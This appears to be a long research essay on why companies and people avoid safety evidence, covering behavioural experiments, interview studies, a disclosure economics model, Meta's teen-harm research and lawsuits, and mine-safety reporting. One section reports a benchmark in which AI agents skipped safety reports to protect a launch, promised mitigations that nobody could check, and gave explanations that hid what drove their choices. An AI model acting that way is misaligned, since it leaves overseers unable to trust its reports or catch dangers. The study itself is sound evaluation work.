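In the second survey, participants read an expert's report that argued for or against the algorithm. Recommendations were 1.1 standard deviations higher after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one, about twice the effect of seeing the figures. Some reports also repeated their arguments in mathematical notation and came from a physicist rather than a sociologist. When managers had to make a yes-or-no choice, the mathematics increased the effect of unfavourable reports but barely changed the effect of favourable ones.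 If this carries over to AI companies, the recommendation at the top of a Risk Report may influence the decision more than the results below it.

These were hypothetical decisions by online participants, fewer than half of whom said they made this kind of decision at work. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the hidden-payoff game. Participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI system had rated a high risk. They could look at the risk scores and an explanation of how the AI had reached them. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it.

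In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants looked at the scores but only about 45% looked at the explanations. Participants who earned more if the borrower repaid looked at the scores more often than the others but avoided the explanations more, by about 10 percentage points in a condition that drew attention to fairness. That gap almost vanished when the explanations contained arbitrary details in place of race and gender, so these participants weren't just avoiding extra reading.

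Still, the 10-point gap is small next to the roughly 55% who skipped the explanations overall. If it measures strategic avoidance, that is a little under a fifth of all avoidance, close to the low estimate from the charity games. Chan's second experiment suggests one source of the rest. Participants could buy an explanation of an AI's loan rating. After receiving related information that made the explanation more useful, they offered about a quarter less for it. They offered more only after somebody walked them through how the two pieces of information fitted together. A manager who already knows something about a model may likewise think there is little to gain from the tester's full report.

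### Why people who know don't fix the problem

The engineers in these experiments had one task and nobody to overrule them. The interview studies cover people in ordinary companies, where problems usually start after everyone already knows about the ethical issues. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI rose over time. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their work, and some said their work raised no such issues. In later studies, most participants could explain why responsible AI mattered, including people with no formal responsibility for it. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

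Organisational support has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and launching products. Product teams often set the timetables and budgets for responsible-AI staff, who then have time for only a shallow check. Leadership often resists fixes that would cost money or delay a launch. The problem is worse at startups, which worry about surviving and seldom have a dedicated team.

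*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports similar findings from 26 interviews with practitioners in 23 countries. The interviewees understood fairness reasonably well, but often gave it lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features. They also described unclear definitions of fairness and few usable measures of it, so even a team with enough time might not have agreed on whether a fairness problem was fixed.

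Lack of skill was a problem among Cowgill's engineers, and more than 120 of the studies in the review also found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training the work requires. In one, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. The same could happen with dangerous-capability evaluations, where there are also many possible tests. A team that runs a dozen and reports them all has complied with a disclosure duty, but its summary can still emphasize the reassuring results.

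Interview evidence can be biased, because people who do responsible-AI work have reason to blame their employers when it goes badly, and managers who refused to delay a launch are less likely to volunteer for a study about it. Most of the participants work in the United States or Europe, and the interviews mainly cover fairness, privacy and transparency. Managers might take a danger of mass casualties more seriously. But many studies, over six years and in different kinds of company, report the same obstacles, so the pattern probably reflects more than grievance.

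The review also has some evidence on legal duties, which is mixed. Practitioners told researchers that the threat of regulation helped them get money and attention for their work, especially in companies that already had a compliance department. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared concerns, probably because privacy law already carried real penalties. But in finance, healthcare and recruitment, where discrimination laws apply, companies tended to make fairness testing a formal requirement without giving anyone the time or expertise to do it properly. Several studies also describe documentation turning into box-ticking. Legal duties therefore seem better at getting companies to create a process than at getting them to act on the results.

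### AI agents that can look before they launch

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading developers. These agents therefore make some of the decisions about whether to check for a problem, and a duty to inform employees does not cover them. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) tested whether models look for safety evidence when they don't have to.

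The test puts a model in charge of launching a system in one of five fields, such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model can inspect safety evidence first or launch straight away. If it inspects, it learns what the problem is and then halts the launch, goes ahead or applies a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a cancelled launch earns nothing. Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how serious it would be, how many points were deducted for inspecting, and how plainly the prompt pointed to the evidence. Each of four models went through all 900 resulting scenarios five times.

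When the prompt offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's older o3 in 48%. The severity of the likely problem mattered most. When the problem was negligible, o3 looked in only 15% of runs, compared with 89% when it was severe. It still launched without checking in about one in nine severe cases.

Probability had a weaker effect. When Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70%, inspection rose by 13 to 21 points in the three models that weren't already near the maximum. The payoffs give some idea of how much it should have risen. If a problem would sink the launch, looking first saves 150 points whenever there is one, so with probability $p$ and inspection cost $c$ the expected gain from looking is

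$$150p - c$$

At 10%, inspecting gains 15 points before any deduction for doing so, which makes it worthwhile when the deduction is 0 or 10 points but not 30 or 60. At 70%, the gain is 105 points, so inspecting is worthwhile at all four deductions. A model that maximised points would therefore raise its inspection rate by 50 percentage points, or by about 25 on average if only the more serious half of the problems could stop a launch. The models' increase was smaller than 25 percentage points, though not by a huge margin. Their explanations were almost entirely about expected value.

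Tafveez used 50 scenarios to distinguish inattention, effort and wilful ignorance as reasons a model might not inspect evidence. The experiment separately varied whether the model lost 60 points for inspecting and whether finding a problem would create a duty to fix it, which could delay or cancel the launch. The table gives the share of runs in which each model inspected the evidence.

| | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
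|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty and possible cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

The top row shows that inattention probably isn't the explanation, since every model looked every time when looking was free and had no consequences. People in the hidden-payoff games, by contrast, often didn't click even a free button. The models mostly skipped evidence because of its price. Only o3 shows much sign of something like wilful ignorance, because it left a free report unread in 60% of runs when reading it might lead to cancellation. When Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 inspected 86% of the time, so it was mainly avoiding the loss of the launch. When inspection was expensive, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected more often if they had a duty to fix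 problems. Tafveez suggests that the wording may have made looking seem like part of the procedure.

The exact percentages in the table don't represent the whole benchmark, because Tafveez deliberately included scenarios in which models had tended not to look. A second check still supports the same reading. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the evidence, changed one feature and reran them. Removing the cost changed the decision in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Removing the duty to fix problems changed 64% of o3's decisions, 8% of Sonnet's and none of GPT-5.5's.

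This is fairly good news for developers, because they control what an agent gives up by looking at the safety evidence. If the evidence appears automatically, or opening it uses up nothing the agent is trying to save, most of the avoidance in this test should go away. Grossman found much the same in people by changing the default. Rewarding agents for finishing quickly would again give them something to lose by looking. The test is also artificial, because the prompt told the models that evidence existed and what they would give up to see it. An agent in the middle of a long coding job might not think to ask whether a safety report existed. All four models are also older than OpenAI's Astra models.

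The models' explanations would be a poor record of why they had skipped a check. Tafveez's classifier labelled none of their reasons for skipping as strategic ignorance, but it gave priority to any comparison of costs and benefits, and every prompt was full of numbers. Rewording a prompt so that it pointed to a report, with no new facts, changed 48% to 80% of selected decisions, but the models mentioned the rewording in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. When the prompt gave a higher probability, Sonnet nearly always mentioned it but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. An employee who reads an agent's log to find out whether it had a good reason to skip a check could easily be misled.

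After inspecting a case, the models mostly behaved well. Opus and Sonnet halted every launch that called for it, GPT-5.5 halted 94% and o3 88%. Tafveez treats inspecting and halting as separate traits, partly because Opus inspected most often but halted the smallest share of the cases it inspected, 53%. That argument is weak because only half of the scenarios justified a halt, and Opus also inspected the trivial problems that didn't. The partial fixes are more worrying because in most of them GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus acknowledged the problem and promised an unspecified mitigation, so nobody could later check whether they had done it.

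## Why a company may choose not to test

In the hidden-payoff game and in Tafveez's tests of AI agents, the evidence already exists and somebody decides whether to look at it. A company with a new product must first decide whether to run a test, because without one there may be no evidence. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this choice for firms that sell risky products. They find that firms test less when the law makes them publish what they learn.

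### The value of a test

Each firm in the model sells its own product, which causes some harm $h$ to its buyers. At first nobody knows any product's $h$, but everyone knows how common each level of harm is. A firm can pay $k$ to learn its own $h$, and $k$ is higher for some firms than for others. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from what the product is worth to them, so a product they expect to be more harmful sells fewer units at a lower price. Let $\pi(h)$ be the profit, before any testing costs, of a firm whose buyers expect harm $h$.

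Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result. If a firm has published nothing, buyers can conclude that it hasn't tested, and they expect the average harm, $E(h)$. A test is then worth

$$E[\pi(h)] - \pi(E(h))$$

to the firm, which is the average profit of a firm that knows and publishes minus the profit of one that doesn't know. The difference is positive because the firm can choose a better price once it knows the harm. It could always adjust its price to sell the same number of units whatever the result, which would leave its average profit unchanged, so the best price for each result must do better than that.

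Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the product costs nothing to make, and the harm is either 0 or 4 with equal chance. A firm whose buyers expect harm $h$ does best to charge $(10-h)/2$, and its profit per potential buyer is

$$\pi(h) = \frac{(10-h)^2}{40}$$

The firm's payoff is 2.5 if buyers know its product is safe and 0.9 if they know it is harmful. If the product is untested, buyers expect a harm of 2 and the payoff is 1.6. A firm that tests averages 1.7, so testing raises its average payoff by only 0.1.

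Under voluntary disclosure the firm publishes good news and keeps quiet about bad news. If buyers assume that a silent firm simply hasn't tested, the firm earns 1.6 after a bad result, exactly as if it had never looked:

| | No test | Test finds no harm | Test finds harm | Value of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm must publish | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Firm may keep quiet | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.45 |

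A test that costs 0.3 is therefore worth running only if the firm may bury the result.

Buyers in the model are less naive than the table assumes. They know that some silent firms have tested and are hiding something, so they expect more than the average harm from any firm that says nothing. Polinsky and Shavell call this expectation $E(h \mid N)$, where $N$ stands for nondisclosure, and the value of a test under voluntary disclosure is

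$$\int_0^{E(h \mid N)} \left[\pi(h) - \pi(E(h \mid N))\right] f(h)\,dh$$

where $f(h)$ is the probability of each level of harm. In words, it is the extra profit from good news, weighted by how likely good news is. Say that half of all firms would have to pay far too much for a test, and the other half pay 0.3 and run one. Out of 100 firms, 50 are silent because they never tested, 25 are silent because they found harm, and 25 publish a clean result. The average harm among the 75 silent firms is about 2.7, their profit falls to about 1.34, and a test is now worth about 0.58. Suspicion makes ignorance more expensive, which gives a firm another reason to test.

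The 25 firms with something to hide can stay silent because buyers can't tell them from the 50 that really don't know the quality of their products. If every firm had tested, buyers would assume that a silent firm had a bad result. The economist Sanford Grossman (not the Grossman of the hidden-payoff experiments) showed earlier that when all firms know the quality of their products, the best of the silent ones always gains by disclosing, until none are left hiding. That process stops early in Polinsky and Shavell's model because some firms haven't tested. Likewise, a developer that withholds a bad test result benefits from rivals that never ran the test.

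More testing isn't always better, though. With demand like that in the example, a test is worth twice as much to society as to a firm that must publish the result. Its value to society in the example is 0.2. A test that costs 0.15 would therefore be worthwhile, but the firm skips it under mandatory disclosure. A test that costs 0.3 wastes money, but the firm runs it if it can keep the result private. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better overall. Much depends on how much of the benefit the seller can capture. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) finds that mandatory disclosure by sellers is better. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), the working paper behind their article, traces this to an assumption that sellers collect the whole gain from a test and so test the right amount.

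### Adding a repair

Firms in this economic model can respond to a bad test result only by changing the price. An AI developer can also retrain its system, filter the outputs or hold back the release, and these options considerably change the payoff from testing. Suppose a firm can pay for a repair that removes all the harm, but only after a test has located the fault.

If the repair costs 0.5, a firm that has found harm and must publish can earn 2.0 by repairing the product (2.5 minus 0.5) or 0.9 by selling it as it is. The firm would then earn 2.5 if the test finds no harm and 2.0 if it does, an average of 2.25. This makes testing worth 0.65, more than its cost of 0.3, so the firm tests and repairs any harm it finds. If the repair costs 1.8, a repaired product would earn only 0.7, so the firm would sell the harmful one instead. The value of testing drops back to 0.1, and the firm neither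 tests nor repairs.

Repairs with prices in between are the most interesting for policy:

| Cost of repair | Value of testing | Free to choose, the firm | Made to test, the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | tests and repairs | tests and repairs |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | doesn't test | tests and repairs |
| 1.8 | 0.1 | doesn't test | tests, publishes, doesn't repair |

In the middle row, the firm would repair the fault if it knew about it, but testing costs more than the firm expects to gain. A duty to disclose doesn't help the buyers of that product, because the firm has no results to disclose. If the firm also had to test, it would find the fault and repair it.

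Mandatory disclosure still has an advantage, which appears only when the model includes repairs. If a repair costs 1.0, a firm that must publish a bad result earns 1.5 by repairing the product and 0.9 by leaving it as it is, so it makes the repair. A firm that may withhold the result, and whose buyers assume it has not tested, earns 1.6 without repairing anything. Allowing firms to withhold bad results therefore encourages them to look for faults but discourages them from fixing the ones they find.

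The bottom row shows the effect of a duty to test and disclose alone. When buyers know about the harm, three in ten buy the product rather than four, so the expected harm from a dangerous product falls by a quarter. But the firm still doesn't repair the product, because the repair would cost it 1.8 and it would receive only 1.6 of the 2.4 that it and its buyers would gain together. Getting this product fixed takes a further rule about what happens after a bad result, such as a capability threshold that bars release.

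Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty would not reduce testing if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American bicycle makers must test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but needn't check whether the smoke is poisonous. A duty to run a biological-weapons evaluation would have the same weakness unless it also specified how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities. California's frontier AI law lets developers make much of that choice in their own published frameworks.

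### Who pays for the harm

The analysis above assumes that firms never pay compensation. Polinsky and Shavell also consider the two main rules of liability. Under **negligence**, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every firm knows the standard and meets it because that is cheaper than paying damages. No firm is liable, so buyers still bear any remaining harm and the comparison between the two disclosure rules is unchanged.

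Under **strict liability** a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring about $h$. The firm then neither gains by publishing good news nor loses by publishing bad news, which makes the two disclosure rules equivalent. It still has some reason to test, because it now pays for the harm and wants to set its price accordingly. In the example, profits are again 2.5, 0.9 and 1.6, so a test is worth 0.1, or 0.65 with the cheap repair. A firm with an expensive repair would therefore still not run a test that costs 0.3.

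The case for strict liability is stronger when the victims aren't customers. People who die from an engineered pathogen have probably never paid for the model that helped to make it. If buyers ignored harm to strangers entirely, a firm in the example would earn 2.5 whatever its test found, and publishing the result would cost it nothing and change nothing. Under strict liability the firm would pay for harm to strangers as well, and the test would regain its value. (No company can pay for more harm than its assets cover, so the incentive weakens for the very largest disasters.)

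In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that American judges would hold AI developers strictly liable, at least while they regard the technology as good for society. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that a developer was negligent in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there is no settled standard for reasonable testing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security. That would work best if courts treated a failure to test as negligent in itself.

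Real negligence cases also differ from the model because juries consider what the company knew. A firm that unknowingly sold a dangerous product may have been careless, but one that sold it after a test revealed the danger looks much worse and may have to pay punitive damages as well. This is knowledge-based liability. In the example, if selling a product after a test has found harm adds 0.5 to the firm's expected legal costs, and the repair costs 1.8 as before, a firm that has found harm earns 0.4 by selling the product unrepaired and 0.7 by repairing it, so it repairs. But before the test, the firm expects to earn 1.6 if it tests (the average of 2.5 and 0.7) and 1.6 if it doesn't, so it would pay nothing for the test.

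The same penalty that makes an informed firm careful also gives an uninformed firm a reason not to test, so it works only when combined with a duty to test.

### Warnings in writing

In 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper, who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, made the optimistic case for liability that depends on what a company knew. An opponent in court can obtain emails and chat messages, so a company can't plausibly claim it had no idea a product was dangerous if an employee had warned of the danger in writing. Managers who receive such a warning know this, so a single email can force a company to investigate, even if the sender has no authority.

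The history of tobacco litigation supports part of this. Three product-liability defence lawyers recount it in a 2023 article for the Association of Corporate Counsel. Cigarette makers faced nearly 800 lawsuits from the 1950s onwards and won most of them because they kept their key documents out of court. In the 1980s, one plaintiff's lawyer obtained a small set of internal papers showing that the companies knew nicotine was addictive. By the end of the 1990s, the industry had agreed to settlements worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

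The lawyers tell this story as a warning to companies. Their advice is the best evidence for the reply to Casper, that companies learn to write less down. They list words employees should avoid in anything written or recorded, including "defective", "unethical" and "risk". They say speech is the safest way to share anything the recipient doesn't strictly need. They also advise anyone who feels a topic is better left undocumented not to document that feeling. Similar advice dates back to at least 2012, when Maskin gave corporate lawyers a seminar, *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance*, on how to avoid creating harmful internal documents.

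Some of the advice is harmless or even good. The same lawyers tell employees to be accurate, to separate fact from opinion and to keep notes of meetings, since a company also needs records to defend itself. But advice to avoid the word "risk" seems nearly impossible to follow when reporting a dangerous-capability evaluation.

The argument and the reply probably apply to different kinds of document. An email needs no budget or approval, so a worried employee can send one before any lawyer hears of it. A study needs a budget, staff and usually permission, which gives a cautious lawyer several chances to stop it. Fear of lawsuits should therefore suppress studies, including dangerous-capability evaluations, more than individual warnings. A record also can't make anybody careful unless someone reads it, and the search of old test logs after the Hugging Face breach turned up some that nobody had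 read.

AI companies already have reason to think about whether to test. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face incident.

### Meta's research on young users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most complete real example of a company that studied the harm its products might do and then had to face the results in public. No law required it to begin the research. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes at least three years of surveys, interviews, diary studies and focus groups, including one survey of over 50,000 people in ten countries. A 2019 presentation included the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", and a slide from March 2020 reported that 32% of teenage girls felt Instagram made things worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

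These figures come from teenagers' own accounts, so they can't establish that Instagram caused the harm. A 2020 study came closer. According to court filings by American school districts, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then shut the research down, but Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better partly for that reason. Still, if the allegation is right, Meta dropped research with unfavourable findings a year before any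 leak had made such research embarrassing.

The 2019 presentation was on the company's internal message board. Meta had tested, recorded the result and told its staff, which is most of what advocates of disclosure to staff ask for. Yet in May 2021 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told the public that research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". The public learned of the findings only because an employee, Frances Haugen, gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing them that September.

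The next day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed senior colleagues that he was considering whether to change the company's approach to such research. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes the exchange, which became public in February 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". YouTube seemed to him to be deliberately ignoring its problems. Meta had studied its problems and received more criticism as a result. Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, put the question more bluntly, as whether Meta should stop researching mental-health harms.

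In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers grow suspicious of a silent firm. Zuckerberg described a worse situation, in which the public assumes a company has no problems if it has published nothing. If buyers in the worked example assumed this, a silent firm would earn 2.5, the most it could ever make, and testing could only reduce its earnings.

Meta continued the research. Two executives replied that it was worth continuing, although one, Javier Olivan, suggested limiting it to areas with a clear link between the product and the problem. Another, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from centralising the sensitive research teams to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising, which would give them better control over who could see the material, and Meta announced the change before Mosseri's testimony to Congress that year. Meta's spokesman Andy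 Stone has since described the company's research as transparent and industry-leading, and credits it with improvements such as teen accounts with built-in protections.

The decision to centralise is perhaps the most instructive part of the episode for disclosure to staff. The leak was possible because ordinary employees could read the research, and a company can respond to a leak by letting fewer of them read it. A company bound to show results to a fixed number of employees, as Anthropic's policy provides, couldn't do this without breaking its own rules, though it could still put less into the reports.

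### Researchers and lawyers after the leak

Four years later, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had in effect done just that. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, had worked there for more than six years, most recently on virtual reality. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes company lawyers reviewing research on sensitive subjects at every stage. He wrote that they refused some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge, and had others redesigned to collect less incriminating data. They also ruled out some kinds of analysis, told researchers how to phrase their reports, and decided who inside the company could see the findings. With rare exceptions, Sattizahn wrote, lawyers edited the results of every report he published after the Haugen leak.

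If this is accurate, Meta's lawyers were intervening in testing, recording and telling, the first three of the five steps. Sattizahn said this also affected the later steps, because researchers often lacked the explicit evidence they needed to argue for a safety feature, so a manager could turn them down without having seen anything alarming.

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokespeople said that lawyers did not edit results and that the whistleblowers had stitched documents together to fit a false narrative. They also said that Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022 and had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. The researchers had alleged that Meta deleted evidence about the sexual harm of a child from an interview in Germany, and Meta replied that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. Sattizahn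 answered that the researchers had interviewed the child's mother with her consent, had collected nothing that could identify the child, and had never alleged a blanket ban. When a spokesperson praised the research team and regretted the mischaracterisation of its work, another whistleblower, Cayce Savage, replied, "We are the research team in question", in answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

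The 180 studies do little to resolve the dispute, because the complaint is about which questions researchers could ask. Sattizahn says the whistleblowers did many of the studies themselves. In the company's favor, researchers tend to resent lawyers' edits, and may see an edit as concealment when a lawyer would say it removes speculation.

Better evidence came from a separate lawsuit, *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four sets of messages that Meta wanted to keep confidential as legal advice, and summarised them in an order. Meta researchers had exchanged the messages between November 2022 and July 2023. In two sets, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their work that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators might use those parts.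 The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of pending lawsuits. The fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation that researchers had planned to give to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Meta didn't dispute the accuracy of the messages. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. Under the crime-fraud exception in American law, such a finding removes the usual protection for communications between lawyer and client. The order explicitly left open whether Meta had actually done so.

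Meta called these "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California held in January 2026 that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to the same documents. A state judge in Los Angeles agreed three days later. Nobody had shown that Meta destroyed anything, and the federal judge noted that the versions from before and after the advice both still existed. But in July 2026 the District's appeal court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, on the narrow ground that it was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

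The courts disagreed about confidentiality but largely agreed on what the lawyers had advised. Whether a report's original version survives matters a great deal in a lawsuit, but much less to an employee or executive who receives only the edited version. A company could keep every draft for the courts and still give its decision-makers a milder account than the researchers wrote.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the appeal, argues that lawyers routinely give this kind of advice, including telling staff to stop writing memos about a dispute. This is a reasonable defence of Meta's lawyers, but the brief also concedes the main point in the reply to Casper, because its argument means that ordinary, lawful legal advice discourages companies under threat of litigation from recording what they know.

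### Verdicts and a settlement

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury then found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health. The jury counted thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services compulsively since childhood. The jurors concluded that the companies knew their design was dangerous and failed to warn of it, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*. The damages came to $6 million, half of them punitive, and Meta owed 70% of the total, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*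 (2026). Meta is contesting both verdicts.

According to the Hindustan Times, the Los Angeles jury relied heavily on internal documents, most of them Meta's, which helps to explain why Meta bore the larger share. That fits Zuckerberg's fear that studying a problem creates evidence, since YouTube, which he thought was avoiding the subject, bore the smaller share. But one case can't rule out other explanations, such as a difference in how much each service harmed the plaintiff. The jury also found that YouTube knew, despite having fewer of its documents.

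In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states, a few days into a federal trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' investigation to newspaper reports from 2021. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research. Meta denies wrongdoing. If the court approves the settlement, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent lifts the limit, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. It will also block them between midnight and 6 a.m. and let them turn off autoplay.

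Meta's own research eventually led to safer products, but only after five years, a leak, court orders for documents and the prospect of penalties that the states put at hundreds of billions of dollars. If the whistleblowers are right, the company meanwhile learned less about its users than it could have.

The juries punished Meta for concealing what it knew. Other companies could conclude that they should study their products, publish the results and fix the problems, or that they should avoid the research so that they have nothing to conceal. Either course looks better than Meta's, and the verdicts give managers no reason to prefer one over the other.

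The settlement partly addresses this by moving some of the research outside Meta. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta will share data from consenting users with a new independent foundation that studies teenagers' well-being. An outside auditor will also check Meta's compliance, with access to staff, raw data and internal documents, and will publish summaries of its findings. But according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor can see only nonprivileged material, so it will be able to read Meta's research but not the lawyers' advice about what the researchers should leave out.

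## Disclosure laws for mines, drug trials and workplace chemicals

Meta's research reached the public through a leak and court orders. The law requires companies in some older industries to disclose dangers routinely, and researchers have measured some of the effects. Three American laws are useful comparisons because they serve different audiences: investors in mining companies, the public that relies on drug trials, and workers who handle dangerous chemicals.

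### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, must now list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must file a separate notice within four business days. Owners must disclose all of this even when it is too small to matter to investors.

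This information was already public, because the federal mine safety agency had been posting its inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day. Government inspectors kept testing and recording as before, so the law changed only disclosure, the third of the five steps.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues studied the law's effects in a 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, published in a journal in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*. They compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with about 23,500 mines whose owners didn't, from 2002 to 2013, to see how much more the first group's record changed once the law took effect.

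Safety citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner, or kept one off work for at least a week, fell by about 13%. The reporting mines averaged 1.45 such injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 people. A company with 1,000 miners would expect 14 or 15 of these injuries a year, and the law would prevent about two of them.

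In coal mines, the only mines with good production data, output per hour of work fell by 7.1% as safety improved. If a miner earns $25 an hour and digs four tons worth $50 each in that time, wages are 12.5% of revenue, and the drop in productivity costs the company about 0.9% of revenue. The drop is also evidence that companies changed how they mined, since better paperwork alone wouldn't have slowed the work.

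Inspectors may have gone easier on companies once a citation had worse consequences. In an earlier study of restaurants, more inspection scores landed just above the cut-off for a better grade after restaurants had to display their grades. Christensen and colleagues checked for this using minor violations, which owners don't have to report. If inspectors had been recording serious violations as minor, minor ones should have risen, but they fell too. Serious ones fell slightly more, so a little downgrading is possible. Public anger after the disaster could also have caused the fall, but the two groups of mines had responded alike to a 2006 disaster and the law that followed it, which applied to every mine. Reporting companies also didn't start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often, which could have been another explanation. This is strong evidence by the standards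 of research on disclosure, and probably the best evidence that disclosure can lead companies to operate more safely.

### Why repeating known facts had an effect

The agency's website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary or a joint venture. The average reporting company owned about 24 mines, so an investor who wanted its overall record had to identify its mines and combine their records. The law required the company to compile that overall record itself and publish it in a document that investors and journalists already read.

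Investors seem to have reacted to the notices. In the two days after an imminent-danger notice, the owner's shares fell by 0.41% on average relative to the market. The fall was about 2% after a company's first notice, compared with about 0.55% after later ones. Before the law, when the same orders appeared only on the website, prices barely moved. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings after a notice, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. These estimates are rough, because only 37 of the 151 companies filed any notices and several of the price effects are only weakly significant.

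Another explanation matters more for AI companies. Senior executives have to certify their company's financial reports, so after 2010 they were also certifying its safety record every quarter. That makes it harder for them to claim ignorance and may prompt some to look at the record who otherwise wouldn't. Christensen and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't measure its effect separately from investor pressure. If it is right, requiring a chief executive to sign a summary of test results might have some effect even where every result is already on an internal website.

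The mine owners also couldn't improve their records by testing less, because they couldn't skip inspections. Surface mines get at least two a year and underground mines at least four. An AI developer that runs its own evaluations can test less, so it has the incentive Polinsky and Shavell describe to avoid testing.

### Heart trials and declared outcomes

Drug trials are closer to AI evaluations in that the people who run them often have a stake in the results. American rules address this by having researchers register a trial in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and state which outcome will count as the main result. For many trials of drugs and medical devices, a 2007 law also requires them to submit the results, normally within a year of completion.

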